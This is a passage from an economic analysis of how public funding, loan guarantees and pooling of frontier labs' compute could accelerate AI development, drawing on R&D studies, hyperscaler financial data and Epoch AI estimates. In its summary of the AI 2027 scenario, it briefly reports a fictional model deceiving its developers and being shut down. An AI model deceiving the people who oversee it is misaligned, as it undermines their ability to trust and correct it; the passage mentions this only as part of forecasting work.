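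The Decoder connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose people must do 20% of a research project themselves, and agents do the other 80% ten times faster than people did. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

20 + 80/10 = 28 days

which is 3.6 times faster. People account for 20 of those 28 days. Adding 10% more agents would cut the agents' 8 days to 7.3 and speed up the whole project by less than 3%. Adding 10% more people would cut the human part to 18.2 days and speed up the project by about 7%, if they could divide the work among themselves.

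In that example, human researchers are still the tighter limit, even though agents do most of the work. If the remaining human work is mostly checking code, a government might be able to relax this limit more easily than the old one, since many experienced software engineers and national-laboratory scientists could learn to do that work. If people are mainly deciding which experiments are worth running, the project would still need the same few hundred researchers that everyone else is trying to hire.

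## When does public money add to private money instead of replacing it?

Public money adds most when a company has a good project but can't raise the money for it, and least when the company would have gone ahead anyway. Economists have studied this for decades, mostly using research budgets and firms far smaller than Alphabet or Amazon. Until 2026 the largest AI companies had so much cash that they were hardly limited by funding. Three of the four biggest now spend more than they take in, and some smaller companies pay much more to borrow than they did a few months ago.

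### Evidence from research funding

Comparing subsidized firms with unsubsidized ones can overstate how much research spending subsidies add, because agencies tend to choose promising firms that would have spent more on research anyway. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies and found that 11 of 33 reported public money replacing private money. These included 9 of the 19 studies of individual firms or their divisions, but only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

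The broader studies can capture benefits that spread from one firm to another, but they can also count the pay rises that Goolsbee found as additional research.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) dealt with the selection problem by using changes in defense budgets, which often happen for military reasons. When a country spends more on defense research, industries that have always received a large share of it, such as aerospace, gain more than others. The paper compared private research across 26 industries in OECD countries (mostly rich ones) over 23 years, and across French firms. It found that 10% more government-funded research led to 5 to 6% more privately funded research. Research employment rose too, so higher pay for researchers doesn't explain the whole increase.

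For small firms, the best evidence comes from a Department of Energy grant program. Officials rank the applicants and fund as many from the top of the list as the budget allows. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, using data on several thousand applicants. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The effect was larger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Howell concluded that the grants helped mainly by paying for prototypes, which showed investors whether the technology worked. Second grants of up to $1 million did little to attract venture capital.

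*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten 2000), an earlier study of the same kind of grant, found instead that grants replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. The firms in its sample were publicly traded, so they already had investors to turn to, which may explain much of the difference.

Tax relief also seems to work well for smaller firms. In 2008 the United Kingdom doubled the asset limit for companies claiming its more generous research tax relief, from €43 million to €86 million. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies just below the new limit with those just above it. They estimated that a 1% cut in the after-tax cost of research increased research by at least 1.1%. The newly eligible companies also patented more, and so did other companies working on similar technology.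 The economists thought the response was strong partly because smaller companies have trouble raising money.

Public research can help private firms without giving them money, because any number of companies can use a published result at once. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) used quirks in how the National Institutes of Health ranks grant applications across fields. They found that an extra $10 million in grants led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

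### Do these results apply to Amazon?

These estimates don't carry over well to companies that spend $100 billion or more a year. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen, 2019) is closer to the AI case because it studies subsidies for buildings and equipment. It uses changes in European Union rules about which parts of Britain could offer such subsidies. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. The whole increase came from small firms, while large companies took the subsidies without expanding their activity.

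The defense estimate also gives implausible results for an industry that gets little public money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government spends $5 billion a year on AI research and companies spend $100 billion. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a 10% increase in public spending, or $500 million, would lead companies to spend $5–6 billion more, at least ten private dollars for each public one. The government is a major customer and funder in aerospace, so a 10% increase in its spending matters much more there.

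While chips are scarce, a tax credit would add less data center equipment than the British estimate implies. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. If all of the four big companies' planned capex this year qualified, the credit would cost about $255 billion. The real cost would be lower, since some of that capex goes to warehouses or foreign sites, but most of the credit would still go to spending the companies already plan. At the British response rate, a 35% price cut would make them want about 60% more equipment. Chipmakers couldn't supply that within a year or two, so much of the credit would go toward higher chip prices.

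Public money could still add a lot by producing knowledge that others can use. If a public laboratory published a method that halved the compute needed to train a model, every developer could use it without taking chips from anyone else. A secret national project would lose much of this benefit because outsiders couldn't read its results. Moretti and his colleagues found a positive effect from defense research, some of which is classified, so secrecy doesn't remove the benefit entirely. But defense contractors often work on civilian products too and can apply what they learn there, which researchers at a closed site would have fewer ways to do.

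### Are the biggest companies running out of cash?

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus what it spends on property and equipment. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua. Amazon accounted for $33.5 billion of the shortfall, Alphabet for $9.1 billion and Meta for $2.1 billion, which add up to slightly less than the total. Microsoft had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

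This happened faster than expected. In May the Financial Times projected that the four companies would have about $4 billion left over in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*. They ended up about $26 billion short.

Alphabet's own results match the newspaper's figure. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that operations brought in $42.3 billion in the quarter, while Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet also put about $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of the year. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that stockpiling its AI chips, which it now sells to other companies, would keep reducing cash flow, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Over the past twelve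 months, Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

Alphabet raised four and a half times its shortfall during the quarter by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. It also stopped buying back shares, freeing more cash that it could spend on data centers.

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after the results, losing $500 billion in value, as Chittum reported, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Investors were worried about AI spending, but also about slower growth in search advertising and Amazon's weak holiday forecast. A lower share price doesn't take any cash from the company. Alphabet does have to issue about 15% more new shares than before the fall to raise the same sum, which its existing shareholders dislike but a company of its size can easily do.

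Bonds have become the main source of outside money. American companies with good credit ratings had sold $1.88 trillion of bonds by November 4, already more than in any previous full year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold over $370 billion of that, about a fifth, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. The credit-rating agency Fitch counts only $277 billion for the same five companies, probably because it uses a narrower definition. Even by Fitch's count, they have borrowed more than twice as much as in 2025.

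Borrowing through these bonds is getting more expensive. *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on forecasts for AI bonds, reports that Meta paid 2.2 percentage points more than the US government on a 30-year bond in November, about 0.9 points more than on a similar bond in April. Meta raised $25 billion in dollar bonds that month. If the extra 0.9 points applied to all of it, Meta would pay another $225 million a year, less than 0.2% of its planned capital spending for 2026. Lenders would have to charge far more than that to change Meta's plans.

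Forecasters expect hyperscalers' borrowing to grow in 2027. *Tech-Anleihen* (2026) gives Goldman Sachs's forecast for their bonds, and LaC News24 (2026) gives Bank of America's estimate of their cash flow.

| Forecaster | What it measures | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscaler bond sales | $420 billion, 60% more than in 2026 |
| Fitch | Bond sales of the five companies, if debt pays for 25% of capex | About $280 billion |
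| JPMorgan | AI-related bonds with good credit ratings, worldwide | About $450 billion, up from $368 billion |
| Bank of America | Hyperscalers' cash flow after capex of up to $1.163 trillion | About minus $163 billion |

Bank of America forecasts that the companies' own businesses will still pay for about 86% of their capital spending in 2027. Goldman expects the companies to sell more than twice as many bonds as they would need to cover the rest, so it evidently thinks lenders will have plenty of money for them. JPMorgan's analysts call their forecast "highly tentative."

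Shareholders may limit AI spending before lenders do, because unhappy shareholders could lead management to cut back even if banks and bond funds would still lend. One investor told Reuters that a 2027 budget of $300 billion at Alphabet could scare the market. The average analyst forecast is already $322 billion, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a separate article on Fitch's report. Fitch expects AI capital spending to peak in 2027 and thinks companies may reconsider their plans for 2028 and 2029. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reported that analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027.

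### Where money is already short

Smaller companies that build data centers or rent out chips have a harder time borrowing. A CoreWeave bond that pays 9.625% interest and comes due in 2032 recently traded at about 75 cents on the dollar. At that price, the interest alone returns about 13% a year, so investors are demanding a lot to take the risk. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that after a recent selloff, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and some companies shelved bond sales. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that financing costs had risen significantly for weaker companies that depend on outside money (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*).

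These companies are the AI industry's closest equivalent to the small firms in Howell's study. A federal guarantee would hardly matter to Microsoft, but it could cut the interest rate for a borrower like CoreWeave by several percentage points and let the company build data centers it would otherwise cancel.

The large companies already provide much of this support. They sign long leases, promise to pay for capacity whether or not they use it, and sometimes agree to compensate lenders if a data center is worth less than expected. Smaller developers can then use those promises to borrow. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of such obligations at seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. That is the most the companies could owe, and much of it will pay for leases and services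 they use, so it isn't comparable with ordinary debt.

Hyperscalers and chipmakers have also bought more than $100 billion of shares in AI labs and young cloud companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The recipients use much of the money to buy chips or rent computers from the same investors. Barr said these sums were small for the large companies but critical for the recipients. If a public guarantee went to a lab that Microsoft or Nvidia would otherwise have financed, it would save that investor money without adding any data centers. Guarantees would add more if they went to projects the large companies have turned down, but some of those projects are probably bad.

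### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, investors and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She said a government "backstop," a promise to cover lenders' losses, would lower the interest rate and let a company borrow more against the same amount of its own money.

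The second effect, letting owners build more with the same money, can be the larger one. Suppose lenders will normally finance 60% of a $10 billion data center, leaving the owner to find $4 billion. If a guarantee persuades lenders to finance 80%, the owner needs only $2 billion per data center, so the same $4 billion can support two. That doubles construction if money is the only constraint. If chips are also scarce, the owner may just outbid another buyer for them.

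David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would take the place of one that failed. Friar said that she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but acknowledged that it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. OpenAI's October letter had also asked for grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers, so the company was rejecting only some kinds of public support.

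Sacks's argument makes sense if a failed lab's data centers and staff move to its competitors. The country would lose some time but keep most of the resources. The argument is weaker if all the labs lose their financing at once, because no healthy competitor would be left to take over those resources.

Sacks ruled out a rescue, but he said the administration wanted to make permits and power easier to get. By June 2026 senior officials were reportedly discussing equity stakes in AI companies, which would tie the government to their finances much more closely than help with permits does.

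The Department of Energy can already lend to power plants and transmission projects, as it did for the Crane nuclear plant. In January 2026 it said its loan office had about $289 billion in available lending authority. But the office finances energy projects, so it could help power a data center but couldn't simply lend OpenAI money for chips.

The government has also taken shares in companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Intel issued new shares, and all the money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The deal made the payments more certain and gave taxpayers a share of any profit, but it gave Intel no more money for factories than paying the grants would have. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far raised enormous sums from private investors, so even new public money for shares in them would probably add much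 only in a downturn.

### What if private investment fell by 40%?

The case for large public spending is strongest in a downturn, but nobody knows how likely one is. In a Federal Reserve survey of 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Schroeder (2026) noted in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* that respondents also had cyberattacks in mind, so the survey is weak evidence of how likely investment is to collapse. Barr said the boom might continue. BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, judged the economic and financial risks moderate but thought the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

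Suppose the four big companies were going to spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and then cut that by 40%. The government would have to replace $400 billion, about 1.2% of GDP. That is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP and one and a half times Apollo's. Columbia Business School reports that its economist Van Nieuwerburgh thinks AI infrastructure could average about 2.8% of GDP during the buildout. A 40% cut from that level would be similar, at 1.1% of GDP.

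If the government bought the equipment itself, it would spend the full $400 billion. Lending would cost much less in the end. Assume that private owners still put up a fifth of the money and that the government lends the other $320 billion or guarantees private loans for that amount. If 20% of the loans failed and the lenders recovered 30% of what those borrowers owed, the loss would be

$320 billion × 0.20 × 0.70 ≈ $45 billion.

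These default figures are guesses. Losses could be higher because old chips lose value quickly and many borrowers would fail at the same time. The government also couldn't limit its support to projects that needed help, so some companies would take cheap public loans for data centers they were going to build anyway.

| Public tool | Amount needed if every supported project is additional | Amount needed if half would have gone ahead anyway |
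|---|---|---|
| Buying equipment | $400 billion | $800 billion |
| Lending or guaranteeing 80% of the cost | $320 billion, with a loss of about $45 billion | $640 billion, with a loss of about $90 billion |

Even the smaller loan program is larger than the total the Energy Department's loan office said it could lend, so Congress would have to approve new lending. By the time it did, some builders might have closed and their workers taken other jobs.

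Loans would also fail if companies had cut investment because they lacked customers. A company with half-empty data centers won't borrow to build another one, even at a low interest rate. The government would have to rent or buy the capacity instead. For now the companies have plenty of customers. Google's cloud division had $561 billion in signed orders still to deliver at the end of September. If investment fell while orders like these held up, the cause would be a lack of financing, and loans could help a lot.

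To see what such a fall would do to the timing of AI, suppose it happened worldwide. Let the stock of AI compute stand at 100 units and be on course to triple to 300 in a year, as it did in 2025. If 40% less spending meant 40% fewer new chips, companies would add 120 units instead of 200, and the stock would reach 220. By the formula used for other delays, that leaves the world

ln(300/220) / ln(3) ≈ 0.28 years,

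or 103 days, behind schedule.

The delay would probably be shorter at first, because chips would get cheaper. Chipmakers would rather cut their prices than leave existing factories idle. With the supply elasticity of 0.5 used earlier for chips, 40% less spending lowers the price by 29% and output by only 16%. The table shows the delay in both cases.

| Delay to world compute | New chips fall by 40% | New chips fall by 16% |
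|---|---|---|
| After one year of lower spending | 103 days | 37 days |
| A year later, if spending has fully recovered | 31 days | 12 days |
| Eventually, if spending never recovers | 170 days | 57 days |

A short downturn does little lasting damage to the timetable, because new purchases soon far exceed those missed during the downturn. A long downturn would do more damage than the table shows, because chipmakers would also cancel new plants and compute would grow more slowly afterward.

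If the government immediately replaces every dollar of private spending lost in the downturn, it saves up to 103 days in the first year compared with not stepping in. A forecaster who had assumed private spending would keep growing shouldn't count this as a speedup, because compute still arrives on the date originally forecast. A forecaster who had allowed for a one-in-four chance of such a downturn could count a dependable rescue as saving about 26 days on average.

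A guarantee announced before any downturn could speed up construction, much as a purchase guarantee to chipmakers could. Companies that knew the government would cover part of their losses might build more now, including projects they would otherwise consider too risky, if they could get the chips and power. But taxpayers would be taking on risks that private investors had declined.

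## How much would one project gain by pooling the compute that others use?

A government could make one AI project much larger without buying any chips, by giving it the compute that other labs use now. Merging the five American labs with the most compute would give the project about three and a half times as much as the largest of them has. Pooling adds nothing to the national total, but it avoids the wait for new fabs and turbines because the chips are already running.

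### Where the two-year estimate comes from

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could complete a training run of up to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and researchers measure the size of a training run by how many it uses. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the project's run would be roughly 10,000 times larger.

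They gave the project $244 billion a year, Apollo's peak share of GDP at the time, for three years. They assumed that 80% of the money would buy hardware and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing power each year. At first-year prices, three years of spending is then worth

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion.

In the first year, a dollar of hardware provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, so the project has about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second in total. That equals about 17 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of AI compute. A newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

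Chips never reach their theoretical top speed in a training run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Berg and Ho assumed an average of 40%. They also doubled the speed, since chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers behind the price figure. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the project could then perform

1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

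Their second method starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year on average. Together these come to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they estimated could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the 40% utilization and 8-bit numbers from the first method, the result is about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which is closer to their headline figure.

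The two annual budgets, $244 billion and $230 billion, are almost the same. Berg and Ho assumed the national project would get all 27 million H100-equivalents that they expected American companies to own anyway, rather than adding an Apollo-sized budget to private spending.

Nvidia's later results fit the projection. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's data-center revenue at $131.4 billion for the nine months to October 2025, or about $175 billion a year. If 72% of that came from the United States and sales grew 70% a year, American purchases would average about $235 billion a year over three years.

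If the project adds almost no chips, its two-year lead has to come from how it uses existing ones. Berg and Ho attribute about one year to consolidation alone, which they estimate in a footnote would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. For that figure, they assumed the project would devote the same share of its compute to its biggest run as a lab does today. The other year therefore seems to come mostly from raising that share, by using nearly every AI chip in the country for a single 100-day run.

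A private lab could do this on a smaller scale without government help, by putting all its own compute into one project. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 24 times the compute used for the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, xAI's Grok 4. Labs rarely publish these numbers, so larger runs may exist. To use its whole fleet this way, OpenAI would have had to cut off its customers and stop its researchers' experiments.

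The project's two-year lead also depends on how fast private training runs grow. If they grow fourfold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, they reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029, two years after the project would. But the same Epoch AI summary gives growth since 2020 as roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, private labs would reach that scale in the spring of 2029, and the project's lead would shrink to about 15 months.

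### What has happened since the estimate

The United States probably had the 27 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026, more than a year before Berg and Ho's deadline. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. According to its *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, which would be about 14.4 million. If the US stock kept tripling each year, it passed 27 million in late July. If instead the compute sold each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate has it, the stock passed 27 million in mid-August.

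Some of this difference comes from how chips are counted. Berg and Ho left out Google's own chips, which they said made up around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, while the newer figures include them. Chips also take about three months to start working after they are sold. Even so, the market has supplied roughly what the national project was supposed to need, and the four largest companies are spending about twice the project's annual budget on hardware this year.

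One company might soon have that much by itself. If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling, it will reach 28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. OpenAI's own plans imply slightly slower growth. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which would be about 20 million H100-equivalents if that means 12 gigawatts. Even then, OpenAI could have most of the compute that Berg and Ho attributed to the whole country for the same date.

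Their power estimate is harder to defend. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents at one site would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants they expected to open in 2027. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so with 10% extra for cooling and other overheads, 27 million would draw 38 gigawatts. Better chips could plausibly halve that to about 18.5 gigawatts, but getting down to 7.4 also requires multiplying by the 40% utilization they list among their assumptions.

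That last step looks like a mistake. A chip running at 40% of its theoretical maximum arithmetic rate still uses most of its rated power, because moving data also takes electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million would need at least 18 gigawatts. Even that figure could be low, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts only the chips' rated power, and a whole data center typically draws about twice as much.

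A single 18.5-gigawatt site would need more than double the new gas capacity that Berg and Ho were counting on, and turbines are scarce. A project could avoid this by leaving the chips at their current sites, which already have electricity, but it would then have to spread its training over dozens of sites. The largest data center in Epoch AI's summary, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, so holding 27 million would take 39 data centers of that size. Epoch AI finds that the compute in the largest data center doubles every seven months. The world's total stock of compute has been growing almost as fast, so a national pool would stay scattered for years.

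Berg and Ho give several other reasons their estimate could be too high. They looked mainly at physical limits, assumed the project would have money and political support, and ignored the rise in chip prices that extra demand would cause. A national project might also start during a war, for example over Taiwan, which would make it harder for Nvidia to supply all the chips.

### Merging the five largest labs

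Frontier labs used a surprisingly small share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had about 1.7 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, and that the five labs with the most compute together had less than half. On those figures, merging the five would create a lab with roughly four times OpenAI's compute, a level OpenAI would need a year to reach alone.

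Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has newer estimates of each lab's compute. They include all the compute the labs use for research, training and serving their own products.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
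| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to 6.13 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's share. By the formula used throughout, that saves

ln(3.5) / ln(4) ≈ 0.9 years,

or about 11 months. This is close to what Berg and Ho credited to consolidation, even though they worked from much older data.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips. The result is still fairly stable across the estimated ranges. If all four of OpenAI's rivals were at the bottom of their ranges, the multiple would be 2.7 and the saving just under nine months. If all four were at the top, Google DeepMind would be the largest lab, and merging the five would multiply its compute by 3.3.

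A government could also take chips from companies that aren't frontier labs. The table shows how much further that could go.

| Compute under one project, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five labs | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 11 months |
| All AI compute in the United States | 11.5 million | 6.6 | 16 months |
| All AI compute in the world | 16 million | 9.2 | 19 months |

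The last row is an upper limit that no government could reach. Taking every AI chip in the United States, nearly twice what the five labs have, would add only about five months to the time saved by the merger. It would also mean taking computers from thousands of businesses, universities and startups.

The government would have to negotiate with only a few owners, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. For much of the pool, a merger would transfer rental contracts without moving the machines.

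The project would inherit several kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google's own processors (TPUs) supply about three quarters of its compute, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Engineers have to adapt software for each kind, and a single training run across all of them would be very difficult. Anthropic already uses TPUs, Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a lab can at least give different jobs to different chips. If OpenAI's successor could use only 70% of the compute it took from the other four labs, it would have 2.8 times OpenAI's compute and save about nine months.

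### Why pooling gains less each year

The leading lab would eventually get some of the pooled compute anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's deal with xAI for Colossus 1 covered the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's operating stock triples, the most a project could gain by taking everyone else's chips falls as follows.

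| End of year | OpenAI's share of world compute | Multiple from taking all the rest | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 9.2 | 19 months |
| 2026 | 15% | 6.9 | 17 months |
| 2027 | 19% | 5.2 | 14 months |
| 2028 | 26% | 3.9 | 12 months |

The saving falls by two and a half months a year because OpenAI's compute triples in ln(3)/ln(4) ≈ 0.79 years, while the world's stock takes a year.

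The value of merging the five labs could fall faster than this if one or two of them pull ahead of the others. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If they split that evenly, merging them would only double the compute of either one and save six months.

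The gain from a merger also depends on how fast the merged project could grow afterward. The five labs had 38% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so a merged project could grow faster than the world total for a while. If its compute quadrupled each year while the total tripled, it would hold all of the world's compute in a little over three years. After that, it could grow only as fast as chip factories allowed, and its lead over what OpenAI might have had alone would start to shrink.

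To keep the gain, a government would also have to control who gets new chips. When the stock triples in a year, two thirds of the chips at year's end are new. Suppose the government had given OpenAI all the compute its four rivals had at the end of 2025 but none of their later deliveries. OpenAI would have started 2026 with 3.5 times its own compute. A year later, its own compute would have grown to 7 million H100-equivalents, and the 4.4 million transferred would add 63% to that. The time saved would have dropped from 11 months to about four, and after another year to five or six weeks.

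New chip deliveries are so large compared with last year's fleets that, to keep its advantage, a national project would need the rival labs' orders and future leases as well as their current machines. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI had in total nine months earlier.

### How *AI 2027* imagines it

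*AI 2027* gives the most detailed account of how such a merger might happen. In its slowdown ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best model is deceiving it. The company shuts the model down and trains a safer but less capable one, which lets its Chinese rival, DeepCent, catch up. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to stop the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

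In the scenario, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. Dean projects that the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year in the same scenario, so the transfer equals about nine months of growth. The extra compute mainly makes up for time that OpenBrain has spent on safety. A forecaster who used the 50% figure but left out the earlier slowdown would predict a much faster project than the one in the scenario.

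The numbers behind the scenario have been close to later figures. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the American share of AI compute at about 70%, and Epoch AI later put it at 72%. Dean expected the leading company to have about 9% of the world's compute around the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about 11% of the compute then operating.

OpenBrain gets 50% of the world's compute rather than the full American 70%, because the other 20 percentage points are in small clusters, run critical services, or would be too hard to secure. If a project had controlled 50% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, it would have had 8 million H100-equivalents, 4.6 times OpenAI's total, and saved 13 months. The multiple is lower in the story because OpenBrain already has a fifth of the world's compute by late 2027.

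The speed of the American merger is the least convincing part. It takes about a month because the other companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff join the combined company. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, acknowledges in its notes that if the chief executives resisted, the merger would be "a huge political and legal nightmare."

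China's merger in the same story goes more slowly, even though its government faces fewer legal obstacles. The Chinese labs start by exchanging ideas while they finish their current work, and they take until the end of the year to share models and divide tasks between data centers. More than a year after the merger begins, a quarter of the country's AI compute is still outside it. If an American merger took six months, it couldn't speed up anything the leading lab would have achieved in that time.

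### What the chips were doing before

Many of the chips in a merged project would already be serving customers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which is running finished models for its roughly one billion users. If the other four labs split theirs the same way, and the merged project keeps serving all five labs' customers, it will have 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute and will still save 11 months.

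If the project cut off all customers, its research compute would rise to seven times OpenAI's, and it would save 17 months. Six of those months would come from ending service to customers. OpenAI could double its own research compute today by doing the same, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its next chips.

Taking more than the labs' own compute would affect other businesses. Google owned about 4 million operating H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which its AI lab used an estimated 1.6 million. Much of the rest went to Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic, whose share is already in the five-lab total. Google and Meta also use a lot of compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and ads people see. These systems used roughly half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI guesses that improving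 them could easily bring Meta tens of billions of dollars a year.

Smaller users would also lose chips they depend on. Some run openly published language models, and others generate images and video or do research in biology and robotics. A project could let them keep their chips and lose little, because most of its gain would come from the first few million chips.

### How much faster would the research go?

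The savings described so far are in compute, and AI research would speed up by less. If better methods account for half of AI progress, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate, merging the five labs would at first bring a given capability forward by only five or six months. That lead could grow toward 11 months as researchers used the additional chips to test new methods.

The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning to a speedup in methods rather than compute. At one point in its story, AI agents make methods improve four times as fast, but overall progress only becomes about twice as fast because compute growth hasn't sped up.

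In AI 2027, extra compute gives a surprisingly modest research advantage. After the merger, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and the two companies begin with models of similar ability. Three months later, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150. OpenBrain's speedup is only a third larger, even though American cyberattacks are also slowing DeepCent down. These numbers are fictional and can't confirm anything about real labs, but they do show that forecasters who take mobilization seriously don't expect five times the compute to produce close to five times the progress.

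How much pooling would improve research methods depends on how much researchers need more chips for experiments. Dean guessed that experiments used only 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and would use 35% in late 2027, as AI agents did more of the research and kept proposing new ones. Epoch AI has since estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If that is right, experiments were already using far more compute than Dean thought, and pooling would help research sooner than his figures imply.

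With 3.5 times the compute, a lab can run 3.5 times as many experiments in parallel, but a month-long experiment still takes a month, and researchers often need its result before they can choose the next one. They could use the extra chips to try several possible next steps at once, though most of those attempts would be unnecessary. They could also run larger experiments, whose results would better predict how a full-sized model would behave.

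## When does coordination add what money cannot?

Besides merging the labs, a government can coordinate them by telling suppliers whose orders to fill first, letting rivals share work that antitrust law might forbid, or getting several companies to build at the same time. These powers could bring AI sooner where money alone doesn't work. But well-funded companies have found their own ways around most of the obstacles, which leaves the government less to do than wartime precedents suggest.

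### Where a market with ample money can still fall short

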